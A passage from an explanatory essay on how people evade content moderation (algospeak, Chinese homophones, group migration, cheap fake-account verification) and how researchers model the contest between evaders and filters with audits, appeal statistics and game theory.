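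The TikTok creators developed their methods by trial and error, much as spammers did with test accounts. They usually began by altering or replacing single words in captions and on-screen text. When they thought TikTok could detect the replacements, some turned to emoji, gestures or whispering. Several found that entirely new words worked better than altered spellings but became riskier once they were popular. One creator estimated that algospeak worked 90% of the time for social commentary.

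Coded wording can confuse the intended audience even when it evades moderation. The comedian Alex Pearlman told BBC News (*The words you can't say on the internet*, 2025) that he had adopted a code name for the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein after TikTok removed several of Pearlman's videos in one day. He said much of his audience would not know whom he meant. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock have since measured this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), using language models in place of human readers.

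The interviews are good evidence of what creators do and why, but much weaker evidence of how TikTok's moderation works. One sex educator said that TikTok removed a video about sexual assault as bullying when it contained the word "harassment" but left up videos that disguised the word, which suggests a filter reacting to the word. But another creator said that TikTok suppressed a video ten times before letting it spread on the eleventh attempt. If results vary that much between uploads, someone who changes a word before a successful attempt will credit the change even if it made no difference.

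The researchers also chose interviewees because they used algospeak, so the interviews cannot show how many creators need it. One interviewee had discussed abortion openly and was surprised that others thought they had to disguise the subject.

The search for participants gave firmer evidence, because TikTok returned no videos for three of the 70 terms and instead showed a reminder of its rules or a crisis line number. It had therefore identified at least three of the disguised terms, though blocking a term in search doesn't mean TikTok suppressed every video containing it.

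### The career of "unalive"

In a 2013 episode of the children's cartoon *Ultimate Spider-Man*, the mercenary Deadpool says "unalive" because he cannot bring himself to say "kill", a joke about what children's television allows. TikTok users later started using the word to talk about death and suicide.

The word "unalive" then spread to places with different filters or none. In University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), the linguist Kendra Calhoun notes that anyone could find it on Twitter with a simple search. The linguist Adam Aleksic gives offline examples in Illinois Public Media's *From cool to selfie to slay*. In 2024 a text at Seattle's Museum of Pop Culture said that the musician Kurt Cobain had "unalived himself", and schoolchildren have written essays about Hamlet's thoughts of "unaliving himself". Dash (2026), in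 *We are going to kill "unalive"*, reports hearing the word in conversation.

No moderator reads museum labels or school essays, so the people who wrote them chose the word for some other reason. Some may find it gentler than "suicide". For others it is probably the usual word, because they met it first or hear it most often. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) points out that users also have other motives for altering their wording, such as making sure that only certain people understand it.

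Disguising words to evade moderation harms people whom no platform is trying to silence. Dash observes that someone who filters out posts about suicide or rape for their own peace of mind will now see many of them anyway, because disguised words that get past the platform's software also get past the reader's own filters.

### Real suppression and belief in it

YouTube, Meta and TikTok deny suppressing posts for containing particular words. A YouTube spokesperson told BBC News that the company "does not have a list of banned or restricted words". All three companies say they remove or suppress only posts that break published rules, and that they tell the user when they do.

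Creators have reason to suspect that platforms limit the reach of some content. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told reviewers to suppress posts by users who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok called this a blunt measure against bullying that it had since dropped. Investigations by the BBC and Human Rights Watch found that Facebook and Instagram had restricted Palestinian users and content in the weeks after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Meta acknowledged mistakes but denied that it had deliberately suppressed particular voices. Meta also openly reduced the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025. In these cases platforms limited the reach of certain people or subjects, but none of the cases shows that a video gets fewer views for saying "dead" instead of "unalive".

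People sometimes change their wording just because they believe they are being censored. In the summer of 2025, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles to refer to protests against immigration raids. Many thought that platforms were hiding news of the protests, but Aleksic found no evidence of it. The "music festival" videos did better than plain videos about the protests because viewers enjoyed being in on the secret, and people took the difference as proof of censorship. A code word can therefore appear to evade censorship even when there is none, and the people using it then have no reason to stop.

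In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) followed 67 accounts on opposing sides of three American political controversies: immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. For most of April 2026, they recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour and divided each count by the account's number of followers. When they treated every hourly count as a separate observation, the gap between the pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian sides had a *p*-value of about 10<sup>−147</sup>, which means that chance would almost never produce so large a gap if the observations were independent.

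The hourly counts were not independent. A video's count at three o'clock is nearly the same as its count at two, so the later count adds almost no information. To test the method, the researchers randomly reassigned the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times, which removed any real connection between politics and reach. The hourly analysis still produced a significant gap 95% of the time. Using one figure per account reduced the false alarm rate to about 4%. With the real labels, that analysis showed no significant gap in reach for any topic, so the evidence for suppression disappeared.

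That result does not rule out a fair amount of suppression. The researchers measured the gap with Cliff's delta, which compares every account on one side with every account on the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first account has the greater reach minus the share in which the second does. Zero means that neither side has an advantage, and 1 means that every account on the first side has greater reach than every account on the second. Their best estimates were 0.08 for Trump and 0.06 for Israel and Palestine, but with only 31 and 25 accounts, the data could not exclude values up to about 0.5. At 0.5, one side's account would have the greater reach in three out of four pairs. Immigration had too few relevant accounts for any conclusion.

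Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, did find that TikTok's recommendations favoured Republican-aligned content. They ran 323 experiments with sock puppets, accounts operated by researchers posing as ordinary users. The two results can both be right, because their study measured what simulated viewers saw in 2024 and the other measured the reach of selected accounts' videos in 2026.

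*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings quickly went out of date. The researchers also ran into the defences that platforms use against evaders. TikTok banned five of their automated accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned their accounts so quickly that the audit could not go ahead.

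These audits test for political slant, so they don't show whether platforms penalize particular words. To find out, researchers would have to post many pairs of otherwise identical videos, with and without a given word, from comparable accounts. Until someone does, the most likely explanation is that platforms suppress some subjects and make mistakes, but much algospeak is a precaution against penalties that nobody has shown to exist.

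### Homophones on Chinese platforms

Chinese users have no such doubt, because the state requires platforms to censor political speech. Mandarin also offers an unusual number of ways to get around a list of banned words, because its many thousands of characters share only about 400 syllables, or some 1,300 counting tones. Almost any banned word therefore has homophones or near-homophones that look completely different in writing.

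Chinese internet users have long disguised their wording to get past censors. After the government made a "harmonious society" its goal in the 2000s, people whose posts had disappeared said that the censors had "harmonized" them. When censors began to watch for that word, users wrote "river crab", which sounds much the same in Mandarin. In 2018, women describing sexual harassment replaced the #MeToo tag, which platforms were blocking, with the characters for "rice bunny", pronounced *mi tu*. In March 2020, censors deleted a magazine interview with Ai Fen, a Wuhan doctor who had shared an early warning about the new coronavirus. People reposted it with the text reversed, in emoji and in Morse code.

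Chaya Hiruncharoenvate, Zhiyuan Lin and Eric Gilbert tested homophones as a way to evade censorship in a 2015 study of Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They took posts that Weibo had censored, replaced the sensitive words with homophones chosen by software and posted the results. The altered posts stayed up three times as long as the originals. For 99% of them, most of the Chinese speakers the researchers asked could still work out the meaning.

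Many homophones are common words, so blocking them outright would produce false positives. The researchers estimated that handling their substitutions would add 15 hours of human work a day at Weibo for each censored keyword. That figure applies only if people have to tell the coded uses from the ordinary ones. A language model that reads the whole post could now do much of this work, so the estimate probably overstates how well homophones protect users today.

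Chinese regulators and Weibo have also acted against the wordplay itself. In 2014 China's broadcasting regulator told broadcasters and advertisers to stop altering idioms and using characters irregularly. In July 2022 Weibo said it would act against users who spread harmful information through homophones and deliberate misspellings. In October 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and the Ministry of Education began a campaign against irregular language online, including distorted sounds and characters, invented jargon and the overuse of obscure allusions. Officials presented the campaign as a defence of the language and of children, and some of its targets were insults and vulgarity.

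Rules like these leave censors with less to interpret. When a topic is banned, someone has to decide that "rice bunny" refers to harassment before deleting a post. If the odd wording is itself an offence, the platform can delete the post without settling what it means, so people who like puns run the same risk as dissidents.

The women who wrote "rice bunny" and the people who promoted anorexia on Instagram used much the same technique. Software that detects it would help Instagram protect vulnerable teenagers, but it would also help Weibo remove posts describing harassment. We therefore can't tell from how well a moderator defeats evasion whether its rules deserve to be enforced.

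### Moving instead of rewording

Some groups keep their wording and change where they meet. Neil Johnson and colleagues followed groups supporting the Islamic State on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, for *New Online Ecology of Adversarial Aggregates* (2016). They chose VKontakte because Facebook closed such groups almost immediately. Between January and August 2015 they found 196 groups with 108,086 followers.

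A typical group gained followers until VKontakte shut it down and its membership fell to zero. *Individual heterogeneity generates explosive system network dynamics* (2017), a later analysis of the same groups, lists three ways a minority of them tried to survive: changing their names, hiding from public view for a time, and starting again after a shutdown.

Overlapping membership helped even the groups that took no precautions. *Generalized Gelation Theory describes Human Online Aggregation in support of Extremism* (2017) reports that on 10 January 2015, 59 groups had 21,881 followers and 48,605 links between followers and groups, an average of about 2.2 groups per follower. When VKontakte closed one group, many of its members still belonged to another, where they could learn of a replacement.

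Johnson and colleagues built a mathematical model in which groups grow by merging and moderators break them up. It predicts that moderators can prevent large groups from forming by closing small ones before they merge. Small groups are more numerous but easier to find and close. The strategy fails if they merge faster than moderators can close them. The model reproduces the pattern of growth and sudden collapse, but the researchers did not test the strategy on a platform.

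A group can also leave the platform altogether. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, examines two communities that left Reddit, r/The_Donald and r/Incels. r/The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, many of whom blamed women for it. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017. It restricted r/The_Donald in stages before banning it in June 2020, by which time most of its activity had moved elsewhere. Both communities set up their own websites and urged members to follow.

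The researchers looked for sudden changes in daily activity at the time of each move, a method called regression discontinuity. A community's underlying popularity is unlikely to change overnight, so an abrupt jump or drop probably comes from the move. They also matched accounts on Reddit with accounts on the new sites to see whether the same people behaved differently. This addresses the problem in the Instagram figures, where a change in who was posting could look like a change in what people wrote.

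After the move, both communities had fewer posts, fewer active users and fewer newcomers. However, former members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalization in their writing, and the comparison of matched accounts suggests that individuals had changed. The researchers did not find the same increase among former members of r/Incels. Two communities are too few to show which outcome is more common.

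Whether such a move reduces the total amount of hostile writing depends on the size of the two changes. If posting falls by a fraction *d* and the hostile share of posts rises from *s* to *s′*, the number of hostile posts falls as long as

*s′* < *s* / (1 − *d*).

Suppose a Reddit forum has 10,000 posts a day, 10% of them hostile. If posting halves after the forum moves to a separate website, the number of hostile posts would rise only if their share more than doubled. At 15%, it would fall from 1,000 to 750. Fewer people would also come across those posts by accident, since Reddit users can stumble on a forum there more easily than on a separate website. The move can therefore reduce the amount of hostile material people see even if the hostile share rises considerably.

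The measure works best for harms that accumulate post by post, such as insults or the recruitment of casual readers. It works poorly for violence, which may depend on a few committed people. In the weeks before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, users of the site that replaced r/The_Donald discussed storming the building and shared maps of it. Reddit had reduced the community's audience but could no longer remove its posts. The migration data can't show whether the same people would have made the same plans on Reddit, or whether its reviewers would have stopped them.

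## What limits evaders and moderators

A platform could defeat any evader by removing every post, but it needs to keep permitted posts up and has a limited budget for moderation. The evader is also limited, because readers need to understand the message.

### Disguise and understanding

Fillies and colleagues describe the evader's problem with two falling curves. Let *d* be the amount of alteration in a message, such as the number of words the writer has replaced. The share of readers who still understand it is roughly

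*U*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*α*(*d* − *β*)</sup>).

This is a decreasing S-shaped curve. Understanding stays high while the alterations are few, drops fastest around *d* = *β*, where half the readers understand, and then flattens out near zero. The parameter *α* sets the steepness. The moderator's chance of detecting the message, *D*(*d*), follows a curve of the same shape with its own midpoint and steepness.

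The researchers call the midpoint of the understanding curve the "majority understandable modulation" (MUM) point. Beyond it, more disguise still makes detection less likely, but most readers can no longer follow the message. Its position depends on who is reading. People who share slang and a history can follow heavier disguise than strangers, so *β* is larger for them.

The evader wants messages to be both undetected and understood, so picks the *d* that maximizes *U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*)). How well this works depends mainly on whether detection or understanding falls first as disguise increases. If detection falls first, there is a range of disguise in which most messages get through and most readers understand them, but if understanding falls first, no such range exists.

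Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick the six words in each that most clearly marked it as misinformation. A researcher altered those words one at a time, starting with the most revealing, to produce five levels of disguise. They repeated this for seven strategies, including respelling, emoji, paraphrase and code words, which produced 700 items. Seven language models then judged whether each item contained misinformation and, separately, tried to recover the original words, to show which ability declined first as the disguise increased.

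Detection declined significantly as disguise increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and recovery of the disguised words declined in 33. With code words, recovery fell before detection did for all seven models. For GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, recovery dropped below half at about 0.85 code words, while half the statements escaped detection at about 2.7 (an appendix to the paper gives 3.7). With respelling, GPT-4o-mini could recover most of the changed words at every level, but it also kept flagging more than 80% of the statements.

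People use code words all the time, even though these figures suggest they are hardly worth using. The most likely explanation is that the experiment used language models in place of human readers. The models had no shared history with the writer, whereas someone who has seen "unalive" fifty times already knows what it means. The test was also stricter than ordinary reading, because a model had to reconstruct each altered word almost exactly. If a code word replaced "oxygen" in a claim that masks starve the brain of oxygen, a reader who guessed "air" would understand the claim but would probably fail the test. In the Weibo homophone study, which used human readers, nearly all the altered posts stayed understandable. The experiment with language models is decent evidence that disguising words makes posts harder to understand, but it doesn't show how much understanding people lose.

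### Choosing a level of disguise

In this invented example, an evader chooses among four levels of disguise, and the best choice changes as the moderator and the readers learn. The table gives the share of messages the moderator detects, the share of readers who understand, and the share of messages that are both undetected and understood.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
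| Understood | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Detected at first | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Undetected and understood** | 0.10 | 0.27 | **0.36** | 0.20 |
| Detected after retraining | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| **Undetected and understood** | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 | **0.175** |
| Understood once readers learn the level 4 code | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Undetected and understood** | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 | **0.42** |

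At first the evader does best at level 3, where 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the messages succeed. Level 4 gets more messages past the moderator, but too few readers understand them. The platform then retrains its moderator on the disguises it has seen, which are mostly at the lower levels. Success at level 3 drops sharply, so the evader moves to level 4, where only a quarter of readers understand the messages and the evader's success rate is half what it was before the retraining.

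The platform's gain from retraining lasts only until more readers understand level 4. Once 60% of them do, the evader succeeds 42% of the time, more often than before the retraining. To bring that rate back down to 17.5%, the platform would have to raise detection at level 4 from 30% to about 71%. It may be able to, since a code that most readers understand has probably reached the platform's staff as well.

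Multiplying the two shares assumes that detection and understanding are independent, which may not be true. If the messages that get past the moderator are the obscure ones, fewer of them will be understood. At level 3 in the first round, the true share of messages that are both undetected and understood could be anywhere from 0.2, if the two groups overlap as little as possible, to 0.6, if they overlap completely. Fillies and colleagues' formula also assumes independence.

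### Errors in both directions

The platform could try to raise detection at every level of disguise by flagging any odd wording, which a moderator can do without understanding the message. In the COVID-19 experiment, all seven models still flagged most emoji-filled statements at levels where they could no longer recover most of the missing words. But the experiment included no permitted statements, so it could not show how many of those this approach would remove by mistake.

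Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, measured both kinds of error in a working system. They tested AutoMod, the chat filter that the live-streaming service Twitch gives streamers. They had bots post more than 107,000 comments from four collections of hateful and harmless text on streams that nobody else could see. With its discrimination filters at their strictest, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages overall and about 7% of those in the two collections of implied hate. The researchers also replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, and it caught all of them.

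AutoMod's reliance on slurs also produced false positives. The researchers had GPT-4o write sentences that used 20 sensitive phrases in educational or supportive ways, which Twitch's rules allow. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of them at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These sentences were designed to be hard cases, and AutoMod correctly allowed 84% of the harmless messages in the four collections. But the stricter settings improved its performance on those collections by only about 1%, so a streamer who turned the filter up would have blocked more harmless speech for very little gain.

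A better model can reduce both kinds of error at once. When Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's guidelines to seven openly available language models, the models caught between 72 and 86% of the hateful messages, compared with 24% for AutoMod. The models may have seen some of the public datasets used in the test during training, which would have inflated their results. Language models are also slow, which matters more in live chat because it needs decisions almost immediately.

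AutoMod misses a larger share of hate against some groups than against others. Its disability filter caught 10.6% of the relevant hateful messages, while its misogyny filter caught 19%. The researchers suspect that a blocklist, which Twitch seems to apply before AutoMod, covers some groups better than others.

The audit covered only English, and moderators do worse in languages with less training data. York and McSherry cite a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, which found errors and inconsistencies in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. The report attributed these problems to the small number of annotators who speak the languages and to changes in the languages themselves. Switching to a newer model would not fully solve this, because a platform that tests the model on badly labelled posts cannot tell how well it works. Appeals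 cannot correct every mistake either. The EFF series quotes a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that automated removal of extremist material may be destroying evidence of serious crimes without anyone's knowledge.

### Review and appeals

People can settle many of the cases that software gets wrong, but they are slow and expensive. On a platform with 10 million posts a day, sending reviewers an extra 0.1% of posts at one minute each would add 167 hours of work a day, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. York and McSherry point out that the work can also devastate reviewers' mental health, and that automation only partly solves this, because the people who train the models see much the same material.

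Appeals give some idea of how often platforms make mistakes. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the European Union have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the Act took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them. Users can also appeal to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) reports that staff overturned 52% of the nearly 600 removals they were able to review. The figure was highest, at 65%, for posts removed under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services.

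Even if half of appeals succeed, far fewer than half of removals may be wrong. The overturn rate depends heavily on who appeals, and many people who lose a post never do. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. If 45 of the wronged users appeal, along with 45 whose posts did break the rules, a perfect judge will overturn half of the appealed removals, although 91% of all removals were correct.

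The same caution applies to posts that platforms leave up. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 63% of more than 2,100 such cases. For reported scams, it disagreed in 86% of more than 1,000 cases, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* (2026). The centre's overall overturn rate rose from 59% to 74% in its next report, *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). That rate covers both removals and posts left up, so it may have risen partly because people submitted more scam cases.

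Independent review is also too slow to keep up with evaders. In the year to March 2026, the centre took an average of 65 days to issue a decision. In 72% of its decisions, it found for the user by default because the platform did not supply the disputed content. Platforms do not have to follow its rulings. A correction that arrives after two months may still help the user, but it is less useful as training data because evaders may have dropped the wording it covers weeks earlier.

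### The price of a new account

Closing an account hurts an evader only if the account is hard to replace. Most large platforms try to make it hard by texting a code to a phone number before they open an account. Vendors get around this by receiving the codes on banks of SIM cards and selling each verification to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a *Science* paper led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

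Verifying a fake account costs little, and Roozenbeek told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025. Worldwide, a verification averaged $0.10 for X or Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok. By country, the average was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.26 in the United States. Prices were much higher in Japan ($4.93) and Australia ($3.24), which the researchers attributed to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID.

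Some buyers pay more than the listed price because some verification attempts fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms have learned to recognise and block them, while a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. At 10 cents an attempt, a buyer who also pays for failures spends about 48 cents per working account at the lower success rate and 11 cents at the higher one.

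The price of accounts reduces an evader's profits, as does the cost of reworking a scam, and a platform can raise that price without detecting more messages. Suppose a fake account earns a spammer 50 cents on average before the platform closes it. If accounts cost 10 cents, the spammer makes 40 cents on each. If the platform blocks the cheap phone numbers used to register accounts and the price rises to 60 cents, the spammer loses 10 cents on each. A scammer who earns $5 per account will pay the higher price and keep operating.

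Raising the price of accounts works best against people who need many of them and earn little from each. At the average British and Japanese prices, 100,000 accounts would cost $10,000 and $493,000 respectively. But Roozenbeek notes that a sophisticated bot can run an influence campaign through hundreds of accounts. Buying 500 would cost $50 in Britain and under $2,500 in Japan, too little to make a government give up a campaign.

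Some design choices seem to make influence campaigns more expensive, judging by account prices before elections. The Cambridge team studied the 30 days before each of 61 national elections and found that prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram accounts. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an account meant to pass as local needs a local number. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most users noticing. The researchers infer that influence campaigns drove up demand, but the index records only prices and stocks, not who bought the accounts or what they did with them.

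It also cannot yet show that more expensive accounts reduce abuse, although Dek thinks this is likely. An older study by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, found anecdotal signs that platforms' defences had raised the price of manipulation, but concluded that manipulation was still "surprisingly cheap and easy". New laws may provide a better test. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms. Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling Russian verifications, though those operating from Russia still sold numbers from other countries.

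Phone rules that require photo ID also burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents. The market sells only new accounts, which have no followers. That is enough for a spammer, but a TikTok creator with half a million followers can't replace them by buying an account. This helps explain why creators put so much effort into wording while spammers use up accounts.

Wrongful bans are therefore hardest on people who have spent years building an audience, whereas a fraudster could buy a replacement account for about ten cents. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal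 and told her she could not ask for another review. Meta said that its older tools, rather than its new AI, had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked it about.

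## The contest as a game: equilibrium, cycles and new moves

In the last section's invented example, the evader picked a level of disguise and then the moderator retrained, each while the other side stayed the same. Game theory analyzes the two choices together, assuming that each side knows the other will respond.

### Two disguises

Suppose an evader can hide a message with disguise A or disguise B, and the moderator can look closely for only one of them in each post. The table gives the probability that the message survives.

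| | Moderator watches for A | Moderator watches for B |
|---|---|---|
| Evader uses A | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Evader uses B | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The evader wants survival to be high and the moderator wants it to be low. If they care about nothing else, this is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

A best response is the strategy that does best against the opponent's current one. Suppose the evader is using A and the moderator is watching for A. The evader's best response is to switch to B, and the moderator's is then to watch for B. The evader then does best to return to A, and the moderator to watch for A again. These four moves bring both sides back to where they started, and the cycle can repeat forever because in every cell of the table one side would do better by switching.

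The evader's average survival depends on how often it is ahead of the moderator. An evader who is always one step ahead survives with probability 0.9 and 0.8 in turn, an average of 0.85, but the average falls to 0.15 if the moderator is always one step ahead. Most real contests fall between these extremes, as in Facebook's four phases. If the evader is ahead for a share *s* of the time and each disguise gets equal time, average survival is 0.15 + 0.7*s*.

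The moderator can do better than chase the evader if it chooses at random for each post. Let *p* be the probability that it watches for A. The two disguises then survive with probability

A: 0.1*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.7*p*

B: 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.7*p*.

The evader will use whichever disguise survives more often, so the moderator should make both survive equally often. At *p* = 3/7, each survives with probability 0.5. Any other value of *p* gives one of them a higher chance of surviving. Game theorists call choosing *p* = 3/7 the minimax strategy because it minimizes the most the opponent can get.

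The evader can make the same calculation. If it uses A with probability *q*, its message survives with probability 0.9 − 0.8*q* when the moderator watches for A and 0.2 + 0.6*q* when the moderator watches for B. At *q* = 1/2, both probabilities are again 0.5. The moderator can hold the evader to 0.5 and the evader can guarantee itself 0.5, so neither gains by changing strategy alone, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two guarantees are always equal in a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options.

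B survives more often than A, whether or not the moderator is watching for the one the evader uses. The evader still sometimes uses A because the moderator watches for B more often, 4/7 of the time, which exactly cancels B's advantage.

An evader who discovers the figure of 3/7 gains nothing, because only knowing which check the next post will face would help. But under a fixed rule, an evader who learns by testing that the moderator always watches for B can use A and survive 80% of the time. Random checks are still vulnerable to repeated attempts. If the check is chosen afresh for each copy of a message, an evader who posts two copies has a 75% chance that at least one survives. The platform then has to make repeated attempts costly, for example by raising the price of accounts.

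### A third disguise

Now suppose someone invents disguise C, which the moderator cannot detect and which survives with probability 0.8. The evader then uses only C, so the probability of survival rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and it no longer matters how the moderator divides its attention between A and B.

The platform eventually learns to detect C as well as it detects A, so C survives with probability 0.1 when the moderator watches for it. The moderator can still watch for only one disguise per post. In the new equilibrium, it watches for A 2/7 of the time, B 3/7 and C 2/7, while the evader uses each disguise a third of the time. A disguised post then survives with probability 0.6. The platform is still worse off than before C appeared, because it has to spread the same attention over three disguises.

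If there are *n* disguises like A and the moderator can watch for *m* of them in each post, survival at equilibrium is

0.8 − 0.7*m*/*n*.

With one check per post, the chance of survival is 0.45 for two disguises and 0.73 for ten. To keep that chance constant, the platform must add checks in proportion to the number of disguises. This takes little extra work if one improvement covers many disguises, as Gmail's text model does for altered spelling.

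A new disguise reopens the game only if it survives more often than the 0.5 the evader already gets, as C did. If a message counts as surviving only when readers also understand it, a code that passes every check but that only 40% of readers understand has a survival rate of 0.4. The evader has no reason to use it, and the old equilibrium stands until more people learn the code.

### Filters that expect to be gamed

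A real filter has far more than two options. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, proposed one of the first general models of the problem. Their adversary can change a spam message *x* into *A*(*x*) at a cost *W*, and earns a payoff that depends on how the classifier *C* labels the result. Its expected payoff is

*U*<sub>A</sub> = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) [*U*<sub>A</sub>(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − *W*(*x*, *A*(*x*))],

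where *y* is the true class of the message and *P*(*x*, *y*) is how often such messages occur. The classifier maximizes a similar sum of its own payoffs, minus the cost of measuring each feature. The adversary's best strategy is simple to state: find the cheapest change that gets the message past the filter, and make it if it costs less than the message will earn.

A classifier can account for this by adding up, for each incoming message, the probabilities of the spam messages that the adversary would have turned into it. A message with just enough innocent words to pass then becomes suspicious.

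Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter, which added up the evidence from each word, missed 94 of the spam messages. When simulated spammers could add 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. The filter that anticipated this tactic missed 93. Its false positives fell from two to none, because when spammers disguise nearly all their messages, one that looks like plain spam is more likely to be legitimate.

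This is close to a best case for the filter, which was built with exact knowledge of the spammers' costs and method. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides play repeatedly, each adapting to the other's last move, and the contest never settled. Spammers added the words that the filter scored as most innocent. The next filter was trained on spam containing those words and no longer counted them as innocent, so the spammers dropped them, and the filter after that counted them as innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two values, much as the moderator's does when it chases disguises A and B.

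The researchers could not simply compute an equilibrium because there are too many strategies. Even ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 distinguishable messages, and a filter can label each one in two ways, so there are more than 10<sup>300</sup> possible filters.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, concentrated on who moves first. In a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. Here the filter leads. In simplified notation, it chooses settings *w* to minimize

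*L*(*w*, *D*(*w*)), where *D*(*w*) minimizes *B*(*w*, *D*) + *ρK*(*D*).

*L* is the filter's loss, *B* is what senders lose when the filter blocks their mail, *K* measures how far they have altered it, and *ρ* sets how heavily that alteration counts against them. The filter's operator chooses its settings by anticipating the senders' best response.

A filter designer could instead assume that both sides move at once and play the Nash equilibrium. Brückner and Scheffer warn that this is safe only if the sender is rational, there is just one equilibrium, and the sender knows nothing about the filter beforehand. The spammers who tested their messages on their own Hotmail accounts did not meet the last condition.

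In practice the order of moves mattered less than this warning suggests. Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on small samples of old email and tested them on later mail from four collections, each divided into 20 periods. Their best leader-follower filter did significantly better than an ordinary one in 57 of the 80 periods and worse in five. Compared with a filter built on the Nash equilibrium, it did better in 16 periods and worse in 14. It also did better in 48 periods, and worse in nine, than a third design, which assumed that the sender wanted only to hurt the filter. Filters clearly worked better when their design assumed that senders would adapt but had aims other than hurting the filter. However, the mail came from archives, so the senders had no chance to respond to these filters.

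### Strategic classification and its cost to honest users

Spam filters are one case of a wider problem. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with an example from school admissions. If a school notices that successful students come from homes with many books and starts counting books, parents can fill the attic with unread books.

Their model has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule *f* that gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant, whose true features are *x*, can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*) and receives

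*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Going from rejection to acceptance adds 2 to Contestant's payoff, so Contestant makes the change only if doing so subtracts less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that its decision is right for the *original* features.

The problem has a simple solution if all costs lie on a single scale, so that *c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) − *c*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)}. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable, and show that the best rule is a threshold on that scale, set high enough to allow for gaming. Suppose a platform gives accounts a trust score, and accounts above 5 deserve to post links. Each extra point takes one unit of effort, and being allowed to post links is worth two. If the threshold is 5, every account above 3 will climb to it. A threshold of 7 lets in exactly the accounts that started above 5. The platform can publish this threshold, because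 it was chosen on the assumption that everyone knows it.

This burdens honest users. An account that starts at 5.5 deserves to post links but now has to gain 1.5 points first. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that making a classifier more robust to gaming also widens the gap between disadvantaged and advantaged groups in the effort they need to be accepted.

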